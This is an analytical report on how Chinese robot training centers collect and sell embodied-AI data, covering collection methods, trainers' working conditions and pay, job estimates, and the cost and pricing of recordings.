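Tsinghua University tested this approach on a large scale with RDT2, a model pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of household recordings from hand-held grippers. Its developers matched the camera and gripper to those on the robots so that the model could control different robot arms without extra training for each, according to CAICT. *RDT2* (2026) describes one set of tests in which the model, trained only on the gripper data, had to handle new instructions, objects and scenes.

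CAICT reports that RDT2 did better than Physical Intelligence's π0.5 at folding clothes, clearing a table and pulling a zipper. *RDT2* also includes separate tests in which the developers trained the model further for each task, and the harder comparisons may come from those tests. The tests without further training are better evidence that gripper data can replace robot data, because good results after further training would mean only that gripper data is a useful starting point.

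Gloves record the movement of the whole hand, including the finger joints, and some models also record touch. They suit robots with five-fingered hands. A glove does not measure where the hand is in the room, so collectors add a tracker or a camera. Software also has to convert the person's finger movements into movements the robot's fingers can make. Sunday Robotics, an American company, has sent gloves to more than 2,000 people, who have recorded about 10 million examples of housework in more than 500 homes. The Chinese company PaXini uses gloves with touch sensors at its collection site in Tianjin.

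Gloves and grippers don't record how a person's legs move, so a humanoid can't learn leg movements from them. *HumanoidUMI* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) combines two hand-held grippers with a VR headset and trackers on the waist and feet. The system records five points: the person's pelvis, both feet and the tips of the two grippers. Software then looks for a posture that brings the same five points on the robot to their targets, stays within its joint limits and avoids sudden jumps from the previous posture.

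The robot, a Unitree G1, has shorter legs than the person, so the software multiplies the vertical distance between pelvis and feet by 0.75. If the person's pelvis is 92 cm above the feet, the robot's target is 69 cm. Distances between the pelvis and the hands stay the same. A hand 20 cm above the pelvis would thus be 112 cm above the person's feet but 89 cm above the robot's. The robot would need a lower table, or would have to use its cameras to correct its height.

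During recording, the person can watch how the robot would perform the movement and repeat it if the result looks unnatural. A separate controller, trained in simulation, keeps the real robot balanced. Wang and colleagues tested the system on five tasks, including throwing a ball, bending down and handling objects while walking, and collected usable demonstrations faster than with teleoperation. This supports the claim made at phase one that recording people is quicker. However, the people in *HumanoidUMI* held grippers like the robot's, while a motion-capture suit records bare hands.

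### Robots at work

RealMan has moved toward collecting data from robots in real workplaces. According to the board secretary, the company helped build a platform in Changzhou, in eastern China, that began operating in May 2026. More than 30 robots were in factories and warehouses by late August, and the plan is for over 100 robots to do more than 1,000 kinds of task.

RealMan's robots are still teleoperated, but from far away. The company claims delays of milliseconds. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 10 milliseconds to reach a robot 1,000 km away and return. Cameras, video compression and network equipment add more delay. If the total came to 100 milliseconds, a robot hand moving at 20 cm a second would be 2 cm behind its operator. That would hardly matter when moving parcels but would be a problem when inserting a plug.

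RealMan argues that only a real workplace supplies unexpected light, uneven floors and faulty parts, and that customers' payments for the robots' work help cover the cost of recording. The first argument is consistent with the Tsinghua study's findings on varied places. But a robot that sorts the same parts at the same station all day also produces repetitive data. Thirty robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record 60,000 hours, as much as the low estimate for phase two, but perhaps from only 30 workstations. The second argument holds only if the robots work well enough for customers to pay for them.

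Eventually, robots could do the work alone and send back recordings of successes, failures and moments when a person had to take over. CAICT rates this data as highly valuable but the most expensive to collect, and expects only small amounts for now. A robot that often fails would hold up a production line, and families may not want a robot's cameras in their homes.

In Beijing's Haidian district, two apartments originally meant for human residents are now training sites where robots wash cups, prepare meals and make beds with trainers' help, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026). Two apartments add little variety, but they show that trainers can take robots out of the training hall without waiting for a factory to hire the robots.

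### The case for teleoperation

A teleoperated recording matches the body of the robot that made it. Nobody has to estimate where a hidden finger was or work out whether the robot can reach that far, because the robot made the movement itself.

The difference is clearest when the gripper is holding something. In the earlier orange example, the robot's record included a command to close the gripper further than the fruit allowed, which kept pressure on it. Unless a hand-held gripper measures force, it records only how far it was open, not how hard the person squeezed. Developers can make the robot close a little further than the recorded opening, but the right amount differs between an orange and an egg.

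Leading developers still use robot data to finish training their models. NVIDIA pretrained *GR00T N1.7* on the 20,000 hours of human video from *EgoScale* but uses robot data in post-training, as Physical Intelligence does for its π models. CAICT also cites an experiment by the Chinese company X Square Robot in which post-training on a small amount of robot data let a model adapt to a robot's low-level controls.

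Technical faults and clumsy handling can spoil a recording even when the body matches perfectly, so phase one may still have produced poor teleoperated data. Tongli's complaint about precision is therefore a reason to check RealMan's equipment and procedures, but it is weak evidence against teleoperation in general.

### Where the methods compete

CAICT rates five ways of collecting real data as follows:

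| Method | Cost | Ease of expanding | Difficulty of mapping to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-camera video | Low | High | High |
| Hand-held grippers and gloves | Low | High | High |
| Motion capture | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Data returned by working robots | Highest | Low | Low |

Grippers and gloves should be in separate rows because they require different amounts of conversion. RDT2 had little to convert because the person and the robot used the same gripper, while a five-fingered glove leaves most of the conversion to software. The medium rating for motion capture also depends on the task, since copying a walk is easier than copying how a hand threads a needle.

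The methods compete most directly to supply pretraining data, where a developer needs many hours from many places and can tolerate some noise. Teleoperation is at a disadvantage here. Lumos Robotics, which makes hand-held grippers, plans with training centers to reach a capacity of a million hours in 2026, which would equal the upper end of CAICT's estimate of the world's stock of high-quality data. Centers with a hundred robots cannot match that volume, even if much of the data proves useless. People in the industry told Yicai that data from collection centers had become harder to sell this year because it generalizes poorly, and that more centers were trying head cameras and hand-held grippers.

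CAICT reports that large volumes of data collected by inexperienced people contain jerky movements, misunderstood tasks and many recordings of the same scene. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes some newer systems that check a reconstruction while the person is still recording, then keep it, repair it or prompt for another attempt. A training center could do the same with trained staff and head cameras, but in fewer places.

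For post-training, human recordings and robot data work better together. Human recordings can teach a model what people do with thousands of objects, and a few hours of robot data can teach it how the robot's arms and hands respond. *EgoScale* combined more than 20,000 hours of human video with four hours of matched robot data. Demand for such robot data probably grows with the number of robot designs and difficult tasks, not with the size of the models. That favors phase three, which has touch sensors and dozens of robot designs, over a site that records one kind of robot moving fruit.

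Shijingshan district plans to link the rebuilt phase one with the other two sites, so that recordings of people, Gaussian reconstructions and world models would supplement the data from robots. For instance, phase one could record a person packing a box, and phase two could test the retargeted movement on a Kuavo and correct it by teleoperation. For this to work, the three operators would need common data formats and matching tasks.

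## The work of the robot trainers

Trainers perform every movement that a training center records, either at a robot's controls or in a motion-capture suit. Most of the trainers reporters have met are in their early twenties, like Zhao Ran at Shijingshan's phase two. Fudi Luo, a former art teacher, repeats the same movements eight hours a day to train humanoid robots in Beijing. "The robot doesn't know what fatigue is, but I do," she joked, according to All About Industries, a German trade publication.

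### An eight-hour shift

When phase one opened in 2025, its trainers worked in groups and put their robots through a daily list of exercises. A Haixia Dushibao reporter watched one trainer make a robot stack one bottle on another (*揭秘人形机器人“学校”*, 2025). The trainer made nearly ten attempts in ten minutes, and the bottle fell twice. At that pace, an eight-hour shift without breaks would allow almost 480 attempts.

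A recording can be invalid even if the robot completes the task. According to CCTV Finance (2026), a channel of China's state broadcaster, the robot may not jerk or stall, and each task has a time limit that a valid recording can't exceed. Zhu Mianrui, who teaches a robot to make oatmeal, goes through the task about 300 times a day and needs more than 1,000 valid recordings in all. That takes more than three days if every attempt is valid, and nearly seven if half of them fail. Zhang Qinfeng, who ran phase one when it opened, said teaching a robot a skill takes at least a week.

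Chen Wenhai, 23, works at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, where he has taught a robot to grind coffee beans and pour hot water. About three and a half hours of his eight-hour day yield usable data, according to Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026). He spends the rest correcting movements and repeating attempts.

An intern in Shanghai, whom China Business Journal calls Wang Ping, described a similar ratio in *数据“采矿人”的兴起和物理AI“淘金”的降本博弈* (2026). Wang spends about 11 hours a day at a data collection site and has a target of five hours of recordings, or 45% of that time, compared with Chen's usable share of 44%. Collectors need a rest after half an hour of continuous recording, and the network connection sometimes fails. Two people are a very small sample, but they work in different cities and with different equipment.

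If trainers at Shijingshan do as well as Chen, phase two's output would be:

- 3.5 hours × 250 days = 875 usable hours per robot per year
- 875 hours × 100 robots = 87,500 hours per year
- 87,500 hours ÷ 6 million items ≈ 52 seconds per item

This assumes one shift a day. The total is near the middle of the earlier range of 60,000 to 120,000 hours, so the published item count fits what a trainer can do in a day.

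Some sites may run longer. Shuzi Shengming Kazike's *给机器人打工了一天，我们体验上了AI时代最魔幻的工作* (2026) describes the day a technology blog's staff member spent in a teleoperation job. They handed in their phone at the door and controlled a two-armed robot from 9:00 to 18:30. More of the part-time applicants chose the night shift, and overtime was normal for full-time staff.

### Who gets hired

Zhang Qinfeng said robot companies often had their own engineers record demonstrations, which was an expensive use of their time. The trainer's job exists largely because people with less training can do this work. The first 30 or so trainers in phase one included people from telecommunications and real estate, as well as many students from the nearby North China University of Technology. Zhang said a newcomer could learn the basic controls in an hour.

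Training takes a little longer at phase two. Zhang Yusong, a trainer there, told Hou that new trainers work independently after one or two days and are fully experienced after about a month. The job requires stamina but not much formal education, although a background in mechanics or computers helps.

Employers elsewhere also check whether applicants' bodies fit the equipment. In the group interview that Shuzi Shengming Kazike describes, more than 20 applicants briefly introduced themselves, and the recruiters asked about their height and weight, whether their hands would fit a standard recording glove, and whether VR equipment made them sick. Almost everyone passed. Hu Shujuan (2026) reports in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots How to Do Work* that Longyu Big Data, which hires people to record at home, wants high-school graduates aged 18 to 40.

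The Hubei center's staff average 21 years old and mostly come from vocational colleges or applied universities, according to Our China Story. One typical trainer, He Ye, 22, graduated from a vocational college of software and engineering in Wuhan and had been a trainer for seven months when Gong and Huang (2026) interviewed him for Hubei Daily. They called him one of the first young people in the province to take up the job.

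It is unclear how long trainers stay at Shijingshan or what share leaves each year. The job is easy to enter because training is short, but employers also have little reason to pay more to keep someone when a replacement can start within days.

### Pay and contracts

Published accounts of the Shijingshan center don't give its trainers' wages. Job advertisements and workers at other sites give a rough idea, but advertised pay should be distinguished from what workers say they earn, because it may reflect a good month that few people have.

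In Shenzhen, job advertisements offered 5,000 to 9,000 yuan a month, and sometimes more than 10,000. Collectors there normally earn 6,000 to 7,000, according to Shenzhen Weishiguang's *我在深圳，给机器人当“老师”，月入八千* (2026). They could make 8,000 to 10,000 when companies were competing for staff, before the companies standardized the work and switched to hourly or piece rates.

People who record at home or take jobs through an agent generally earn less. Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, met Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province who spends six hours a day filming herself doing housework. Xiao Pan, a part-time worker, told Beijing Daily (*数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”*, 2026) that she made 147 yuan after insurance for a day's work through an agent. That is almost ten hours' pay at her rate of 15 yuan an hour.

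| Work | Kind of figure | Pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time teleoperation and head-camera recording | Advertised | 8,000–12,000 a month | China Business Journal |
| Recording at home | Advertised | 3,000–4,000 a month | Hu Shujuan |
| Recording with hand-held grippers | Advertised | About 20 an hour or 200 a day | The Standard |
| Data collection in Shenzhen | Reported | 6,000–7,000 a month | Shenzhen Weishiguang |
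| Recording in a small city | Reported | 6,000–7,000 a month, about 5,000 in slow months | Hu Shujuan |
| Internship in Shanghai | Reported | 4,000–5,000 a month | China Business Journal |
| One day of teleoperation | Reported | 200–250 | Shuzi Shengming Kazike |
| Filming housework in Shandong | Reported | 20 an hour | Rest of World |
| Part-time work through an agent | Reported | 15 an hour | Beijing Daily |

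The first job in the table, a full-time position, also came with social insurance, a housing fund and weekends off. Other trainers work as interns, on daily contracts or through outsourcing. Wang Huijun, who heads a data collection company, told Hu that many robot companies hire collectors through outside firms. Most of the advertisements that Beijing Daily found were for part-time work.

Some companies pay only for valid recordings, so their workers, unlike those on a monthly salary, lose income when a recording is rejected. Gao Shaolong, head of the Beijing data company Jiyuan Zhihang, told Beijing Daily that the company pays 70 yuan per valid hour. Someone with Chen's ratio of usable to total time would earn about 31 yuan per hour worked at that rate. A mother of two whom the newspaper interviewed works about six hours each weekday and earns a little over 4,000 yuan a month, or roughly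 30 yuan an hour.

Reports of much higher pay usually concern other jobs. Wallstreetcn's *缺人！年薪最高80万元，“机器人教练”成职场新风口* puts the pay of a "robot coach" at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year. The figure comes from a company manager in Ningbo who had dozens of vacancies for engineers to set up robots in factories. In 2025, employers offered robotics algorithm engineers an average of 25,368 yuan a month, according to TechNode (2025). That is about four times what a collector in Shenzhen earns.

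### An official occupation

China added "artificial intelligence trainer" to its official list of occupations in 2020. The job covers labeling data, improving algorithms and maintaining AI systems. In Shanghai, 16,300 people took assessments for the job in 2025 and nearly 11,000 received a certificate, according to China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). These figures include all AI trainers, so they don't show how many people train robots.

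In September 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced 11 new occupations and 23 narrower job types, Li Lei (2026) reports in *Digital, green professions lead list of updated jobs*. One of the new occupations is "embodied AI robot application technician". According to China Business Journal, this occupation contains two job types, robot data collector and robot trainer. The interns the publication met did not know that their work now had an official name.

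The occupation covers very different kinds of work, though people commonly use the two names as synonyms. China Daily's *Embodied AI sector creates new jobs* (2026) presents Tang Zixiang, who works for a robot company in Chongqing, as an example of the new technician. Tang, who has a postgraduate background in computer science, trains AI models, installs them on robot arms, and tests whether the robots can recover from a failed operation. Someone who stacks bottles at Shijingshan is probably better described as a data collector.

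The shared occupation could in time become a career ladder from collecting data to training models. Zhang Qinfeng said that some of phase one's student interns had gone on to more complex work such as data analysis, and that the center was willing to offer jobs. Shenzhen Weishiguang found no path to promotion for the collectors it described. Both accounts are believable, because students at a technical university already have some of the knowledge the next job requires. The official title does not provide that knowledge or guarantee a wage or insurance. Gao Shaolong, whose company depends on part-time collectors, said the industry still needs common rules to define responsibilities and protect their rights.

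### What trainers like and dislike

Liu Genlin, a 22-year-old collector at AgiBot in Shanghai, told China Daily that he took the job because the market for humanoid robots was booming and he wanted to see how the machines learn. Yan (2026), *Wuhan's robot trainers speak of small roles in big task*, describes young trainers in Hubei who also find meaning in work that looks dull from outside. Chinese state media have reason to prefer such accounts, but *一举一动胸中有数 机器人后另有高人* (2026), in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, includes a similar one. Huang Jian, 30, left a job as a process engineer at a car-parts factory to collect data in Guangzhou. He may spend six hours putting a parcel on a shelf and taking it down again, and do the same the next day. He calls the work tiring but thinks the industry has prospects.

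Rest of World's January 2026 account, summarized in SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), was bleaker. At a Shanghai robot company, hundreds of young people wore VR headsets and exoskeletons while they folded clothes, stacked blocks or opened and closed a microwave door hundreds of times. One of them, a 20-year-old computer science student, said they called themselves "cyber-laborers", but added, "It's a fine gig, though it's a bit boring." Full-time staff who live on the wage may see it differently, since they can't leave as easily as a part-time student. A recent graduate in Shenzhen compared the job to tightening screws in a factory for slightly better pay.

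Xiaoyuan, a part-time collector interviewed by Beijing Daily, had aching arms and hands from the work. He wore a heavy head camera, held a mechanical gripper in each hand, and had to keep his head still and his arms in the air while he repeated a movement dozens or even hundreds of times. The head-camera helmet that Shenzhen Weishiguang describes weighs more than a kilogram and draws power from a battery on the belt. A trainer who operates a robot does not necessarily carry this equipment, but holds hand controllers and may wear a headset for much of the day. These individual accounts do not show how many trainers suffer lasting injuries.

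Boredom and fatigue are also a problem for the customer. Xie Siyuan, an investor at Yijing Capital, told China Business Journal that tired collectors produce worse and more expensive data, and that constant repetition does little to help a robot handle new situations. The Tsinghua study of imitation learning supports the second point, since extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. A center that changed the room and the objects more often would make the work less monotonous and the data more useful. But it would record fewer items per shift, so it would appear less productive as long as centers measure their output in items.

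Some critics also object that trainers are teaching machines to replace people. Zhang Qinfeng dismissed this concern in 2025, saying that training humanoid robots would create at least several dozen kinds of job. But Carson Lin, who sells robot data in the southern city of Dongguan, uses the prospect of replacing workers to persuade factory owners. According to Rest of World, he pays them to let their workers wear head cameras and points out that the trained robots will one day work in their factories. It is unclear how much of the money reaches the workers.

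Few humanoids can do practical production work yet, so they are unlikely to replace many factory workers soon, though automation may affect the trainers earlier.

### How many jobs?

Job postings in the humanoid robot sector rose 409% from the first five months of 2024 to the same period in 2025, according to the recruitment platform Zhaopin. Reports on robot trainers often cite this figure, but it includes postings for engineers and software developers, so it does not measure demand for trainers.

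The size of the increase is also unclear without the starting number, because a rise of 409% could mean going from 100 postings to 509 or from 10,000 to 50,900. The number of job seekers rose by 396% in the same period, so there were only about 3% more postings per applicant than a year earlier (5.09 ÷ 4.96 ≈ 1.03), and finding a job had hardly become easier.

Known headcounts are small. Phase two at Shijingshan has nearly 200 trainers. Our China Story counted 90 data collectors, 30 reviewers and 15 operations staff at the Hubei center. According to SiliconANGLE, Rest of World found more than 40 state-funded training centers, about two dozen of them fully operational. At 200 trainers per center, 24 centers would employ 4,800 trainers and 40 would employ 8,000. The real number is probably lower, because Shijingshan is among the largest centers.

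State media also report a forecast of more than one million new jobs within five years. The forecast includes jobs other than training, such as managing groups of working robots, and gives no figure for full-time jobs. One million trainers would require 5,000 centers with 200 trainers each.

A better test is how much work the demand for data would create. At Chen's rate of 875 usable hours a year, different estimates of that demand lead to very different results:

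| Amount of data | Origin of the figure | Full-time work for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | JD.com's two-year goal for the city of Suqian | 11,400 people |
| 12.7 million hours | The estimate cited by CAICT | 14,500 people |
| 10 billion hours | Gao Shaolong's figure for general-purpose robots | 11.4 million people |

At Chen's rate, JD.com's goal of ten million hours would take about 5,700 people two years. If head-camera wearers each recorded six hours of usable data a day, more than Chen does, about 3,300 would be enough. Rest of World reports that the company eventually wants 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part. If all 600,000 shared the ten million hours equally, each would record less than 17 hours. JD.com may collect far more than that outside Suqian, but most participants will probably earn some extra income rather than a living.

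Gao's figure would make robot training one of China's larger occupations. But at the 70 yuan per valid hour that his company pays, ten billion hours would cost 700 billion yuan in wages. Our China Story forecasts that the entire Chinese embodied AI market will reach 400 billion yuan in five years. For wages to fit within a market of that size, companies would have to pay much less per hour, use much less data, or get most of it without paying people by the hour.

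### From trainers to reviewers and part-timers

Software is already taking over part of the work done after a recording is made. The Hubei center had one reviewer for every three collectors. If AI models like those used by the Qwen team could clear a hypothetical 80% of recordings without human help, 6 of the 30 reviewers could handle the rest. They would see only the doubtful cases, so their work would be harder and might require more experience. A center might instead use the time saved to check more recordings.

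A training center in Wuhan had 40 trainers in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). They produced more than 20,000 usable items a day, or more than 500 each. If this is the Hubei center that once had 90 collectors, its collecting staff has more than halved. But the report may describe another center or count staff differently, so it is weak evidence of job losses.

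Recording without a robot changes who does the work and where. About 100 people collect robot data for Longyu Big Data, and nearly 60% of them are stay-at-home mothers who work part-time. Gao Bo can earn money while she looks after her teenage son. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she told Rest of World. Gao Shaolong expects part-timers to remain the main workforce for a long time and says companies can already call on nearly a million of them. Wang Huijun expects the jobs to move to smaller cities, where land and labor cost less than in Beijing.

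Centers may also need fewer people for teleoperation. If robots learn more from their own attempts, one trainer could watch several and step in when one gets stuck. With four robots per person, phase two's 100 robots would need 25 trainers per shift instead of 100. Those trainers would not have to be in Beijing. Haixia Dushibao's report on phase one mentions workers in the Philippines who were already controlling towel-folding robots in the United States.

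## What is sold, to whom and at what cost

Trainers' wages make up much of the cost of a recording, and a center has to recover them from its customers. CAICT calls data sales the most direct source of income for training centers, most of which have been open for less than a year.

### What customers can buy

Chinese training centers offer, or plan to offer, six main services:

- recordings made to order, with the customer's choice of task, robot and equipment
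- ready-made datasets, which a center can sell more than once
- cleaning and labeling
- training a model, or tuning one for a particular robot
- testing a robot in a mock workplace before it goes to a real one
- use of the hall, the robots and the computers

CAICT expects centers to combine these into "training as a service". A developer without its own site would do everything at the center, from recording to testing, and pay by training time, computing power or amount of data. This is a long-term goal, and most centers still mainly record and deliver data. Some also earn money from work largely unrelated to training. The center in Sichuan, for example, supplies robot guides to a natural history museum in Chengdu and an ice park in Harbin.

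Shijingshan advertises most of these products and services. A promotional article on China.com about the district's data platform also promises pilot testing, certification, model adaptation and trials with real robots. It is unclear how much customers have bought.

### Factories, model developers and trading platforms

Zhu Kai told Global Times that the center's main clients are industrial companies that want robots for specific workstations, AI model developers, and data-trading platforms.

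The center can copy a workplace for industrial companies. According to CAICT, it has reproduced a production line of ZTE, a maker of telecom equipment, and a workshop of the carmaker FAW. The copies show where the tasks came from, but not whether either company pays for data. CAICT says demand from companies that would use the robots has been relatively weak so far.

Model developers are currently the more important customers. Centers sell mainly to China's leading model and robot companies, and then to universities and research institutes. But CAICT also finds that nearly every innovative company in the field has its own collection site. The best customers can collect much of the data themselves, so a center has to offer something they lack, such as a different robot or a rare task.

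The trading platforms add little demand themselves because they are intermediaries, and a listing brings in income only when someone buys the data. JD.com's cloud business opened one in April 2026, where each listing describes how the data was collected, what it shows and what the buyer may do with it. In July, Yicai reported that PaXini, the company with the glove-based collection site in Tianjin, had put several thousand hours of recordings on the JD.com platform.

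### When sharing saves money

Suppose a company buys a robot for 300,000 yuan, within the range CAICT gives for humanoids, and expects to use it for three years. If it needs only 50 usable hours of data a year, the robot alone costs 2,000 yuan per usable hour. A center that records 875 usable hours a year with the same robot, as in the earlier estimate based on one trainer's working day, pays about 114 yuan per usable hour for the robot.

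The saving depends on keeping the robots busy. A center of several thousand square meters costs tens of millions of yuan to build, and sometimes more than 100 million, with robots the largest expense. These costs hardly change when orders stop.

A center can save more by selling the same recordings repeatedly. With two buyers, each has to cover only half the cost, apart from any work to adapt the data. However, data from one robot model is often hard to use on another, as Liu Jia (2026) reports in *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks*. A factory may also refuse to let competitors buy recordings of its production process.

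Ownership is another obstacle to reselling data. The workplace's owner, the robot's maker and the person who performed the task may all have a claim to a recording, and CAICT warns that unclear rights could lead to disputes. Sharing robots is therefore a stronger reason to have a public center than reselling data, at least until data works on more kinds of robot.

### What could make up 275 yuan an hour

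CAICT cites a figure from IT Juzi, a Chinese business database, of about 275 yuan per usable hour of teleoperated data for large operations. Small ones can pay several thousand. The 275 yuan includes labor, the depreciation of equipment and the cost of the workplaces, but IT Juzi's figure is a single total. One way to arrive at it, for a robot with one trainer and 875 usable hours a year, is:

- **Labor:** a trainer who costs the center 8,000 yuan a month, including insurance, costs 96,000 yuan a year, or about 110 yuan per usable hour.
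- **Robot:** 300,000 yuan over three years is 100,000 yuan a year, or about 114 yuan per usable hour.
- **Premises and everything else:** the remaining 51 yuan has to pay for rent, mock workplaces, repairs, labeling and checking. That is about 45,000 yuan per robot per year.

The wage is a little above what collectors in Shenzhen normally earn, to allow for the employer's contributions. A more expensive robot or a Beijing rent would change the split. With these assumptions, the cost per usable hour varies as follows:

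| Situation | Labor | Robot | Premises and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full shift | 110 | 114 | 51 | 275 yuan |
| Half as much usable data per shift | 220 | 228 | 102 | 550 yuan |
| Robot used on half the days, trainer paid only for those days | 110 | 228 | 102 | 440 yuan |
| Two full shifts | 110 | 57 | 26 | 193 yuan |
| One robot with 50 usable hours a year | 110 | 2,000 | 890 | 3,000 yuan |

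The last row fits the several thousand yuan that CAICT gives for small operations. An idle robot is expensive, but bad recordings cost even more because the center has also paid someone to make them.

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which runs the city's other large training base, had this problem when it started. Its manager, Jiang Weilai, told Liu that 50% of the data had passed inspection three months earlier. Lights were too bright for the cameras, and robots knocked against props. By March 2026 the share had risen to 95%. If other costs stayed the same, the increase cut the cost of a usable hour by 47%. A center that pays 275 yuan per usable hour at a 95% pass rate would pay about 520 yuan at 50%.

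Staffing also affects costs at Shijingshan, where phase two has nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots. If all the trainers work the same shift and output per robot stays the same, labor costs 220 yuan per usable hour and the total cost rises to 385 yuan.

At 275 yuan an hour, ten million hours would cost 2.75 billion yuan. The total would be 5.5 billion if the usable time halved, and about 1.9 billion with two shifts. A company that wanted all the data within a year would need more cash at the start, because it would have to buy 11,400 robots at 300,000 yuan each, a total of 3.4 billion yuan, before recording began. The 275 yuan includes only one year's share of that purchase, and the robots would still have two years of work left after the first.

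### What buyers pay

CAICT puts the price of simple, ready-made recordings made without a robot at around 100 yuan an hour. Data from real robots sells for several hundred to more than 1,000 yuan, and complex orders cost more.

The cheaper product leaves little room for profit. Gao Shaolong's company pays its collectors 70 yuan per valid hour. A company that pays the same and sells at 100 yuan has 30 yuan left for equipment, checking and other costs. Some employers pay less, such as those offering about 20 yuan an hour for work with hand-held grippers. That is about 45 yuan per usable hour if 44% of the time is usable, as it was for the trainer in Hubei.

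CAICT's own calculation suggests that centers can't count on the 1,000-yuan price that makes robot data look far more profitable. That price is nearly four times the estimated cost. For a center that costs 50 million yuan to build and produces 100,000 hours of data a year, data sales alone would take more than three years to pay back the investment, even if customers bought every hour.

To recover 50 million yuan in three years, the center needs a surplus of 16.7 million yuan a year, or 167 yuan per hour. Labor, premises and other running costs come to about 161 yuan per hour in the breakdown above, so the center would have to charge around 328 yuan, near the bottom of CAICT's range. At 1,000 yuan, it would recover its investment in about seven months. CAICT must therefore expect either low average prices or much higher running costs.

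If the center sold only half its data, at 328 yuan, but still paid all its staff, it would take in 16.4 million yuan a year and spend 16.1 million, leaving almost nothing to pay back the investment.

Few transactions are public. In early 2026, Zhujing Intelligent, a data supplier, completed what CAICT calls China's first sale of an embodied AI dataset on a data exchange, in Jiangsu province. The buyer was a leading Shanghai developer of large AI models. The dataset had about 25,000 items from offices, supermarkets, restaurants and homes, according to *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (2026), a contributor's column on the technology site TMTPost. Published accounts give no price. If the items average 12 to 36 seconds, the range of the earlier estimates for phase two, the dataset has 83 to 250 hours of data. Even at 1,000 yuan an hour, it would cost no more than 250,000 yuan, a small sum for a center that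 spends tens of millions on robots.

CAICT attributes the wide range of prices to differences in how centers collect and label data, and to the lack of a common pricing standard. Buyers also have few ways to test data before they pay. A company that can't tell good recordings from bad has little reason to pay extra for good ones, so third-party quality checks could let careful centers charge more.

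### Capacity, orders and deliveries

Reports often present a center's capacity as a sign of demand. But capacity shows what the robots could produce, orders what customers have agreed to buy, and deliveries what they have received. Payments would be the best evidence, and they are the hardest to find. The main figures for three large centers are:

| Center | Capacity per year | Signed orders | Delivered to outside customers |
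|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Innovation Center | 180,000 hours | No public total | Nearly 30,000 hours |
| Wuxi | About 10 million items | 30,000 hours from 20 clients | No public total |
| Shijingshan | Nearly 20 million items | No public total | No public total |

The Beijing Innovation Center's capacity equals 500 hours a day for 360 days. *Beijing targets humanoid robots as priority industry* (Guo and Yang, 2026) reports that its base reached that daily output by June, with more than 120 robots. Deliveries have grown more slowly. The total delivered was nearly 20,000 hours in both March and June. Beijing Daily reported that it was nearly 30,000 by September, and China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026) gave the same number in October.

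From March to September, the base delivered very roughly 10,000 hours, or about 1,800 a month. At 500 hours a day, it could have produced 15,000 a month. Yet Beijing Daily reports that more than 70% of its capacity serves outside customers, which would be at least 126,000 hours a year. These numbers are compatible if customers are still waiting for large orders, or if the base runs well below capacity and the 70% refers to its actual output. Either way, the nearly 30,000 hours delivered are good evidence of some demand, but not of demand for 180,000 hours a year.

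At 300 to 1,000 yuan an hour, the delivered data would be worth 9 to 30 million yuan. Actual income may be lower, because the published total does not separate paid orders from data supplied free or as part of a joint project. The base's product manager, Shi Mingwei, told China Youth Daily that many centers advertise huge totals, but that 10,000 hours of high-quality data may be worth more to the industry than a million repetitive hours.

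In Wuxi, an industrial city near Shanghai, the local data group had signed 20 clients and orders for 30,000 hours by June 2026, an average of 1,500 hours per client, according to the TMTPost column. The orders would be worth 3 million yuan at the price of simple robot-free data and 30 million at 1,000 yuan an hour. The actual value may be nearer the lower figure, because the group is also putting lightweight recording devices on factory workers, which it says cuts the cost of data to a third. The orders cover 3% of the million hours it plans to collect.

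The Shijingshan center has named groups of customers but has not published any data contracts. The best-documented deals connected with it are a district company's purchases of robots. Beijing Daily reports that phase two records data according to companies' real needs, which suggests custom orders. At the earlier estimate of 87,500 usable hours a year and a cost of 275 yuan per hour, phase two alone would have to earn about 24 million yuan a year to break even.

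Even a payment may not mean that data was delivered. The TMTPost column summarizes an October investigation by the business magazine Caijing, in which a data trader described a deal worth several million yuan. One side bought hardware and the other bought data, but neither delivered anything, and the money only moved through the accounts. Caijing named no companies, and according to the column, no regulator or auditor has confirmed the claims. They are still a reason to look for customers who use the data and buy more.

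PaXini's founder, Xu Jincheng, told Securities Times in an interview titled *对话帕西尼创始人兼CEO许晋诚* that good data is scarce and demand remains strong. People in the industry had told Yicai that data from collection centers was becoming harder to sell. Both may be right if buyers have enough recordings of robots folding towels but want touch data like PaXini's.

### Competing with free data

Training centers also compete with free datasets, such as the Beijing Innovation Center's RoboMIND. OpenLET, a data-sharing community led by Leju, had released more than 1,000 hours of robot data by July 2026, according to the TMTPost column.

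The amounts are larger for recordings of people. *京东云联合智源开源行业首个“观测—意图—动作”具身数据集* (2026) reports that in November the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published HumanCOIN, which has 12,500 hours of first-person recordings, 2,000 of them from JD.com's cloud business. At the September trade fair, CCTV News met a data company that had given away more than 100,000 hours from 15,000 scenes. At 100 yuan an hour, the recordings would have sold for over 10 million yuan.

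These free datasets probably push down the price of general recordings, because a developer who needs first-person video for pretraining can start with free data and buy only what is missing. No public price series shows a fall, so this is an inference from the products on offer. The effect on robot data should be smaller, because RoboMIND and OpenLET together have only about 2,000 hours and few customers will find their own robot doing their own task in them. Custom recordings for a factory face the least competition from free data.

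Companies can also profit from giving data away. Leju's free recordings come from its own Kuavo robots, so they make those robots more attractive to researchers. A data company can use a free dataset to show the quality of its data to buyers who can't otherwise test it. Dong Xiaochao, an exhibitor who spoke to CCTV News about the 100,000-hour release, wanted to make data easier for small companies and research institutes to get, and to standardize it so that several teams can use the same set.

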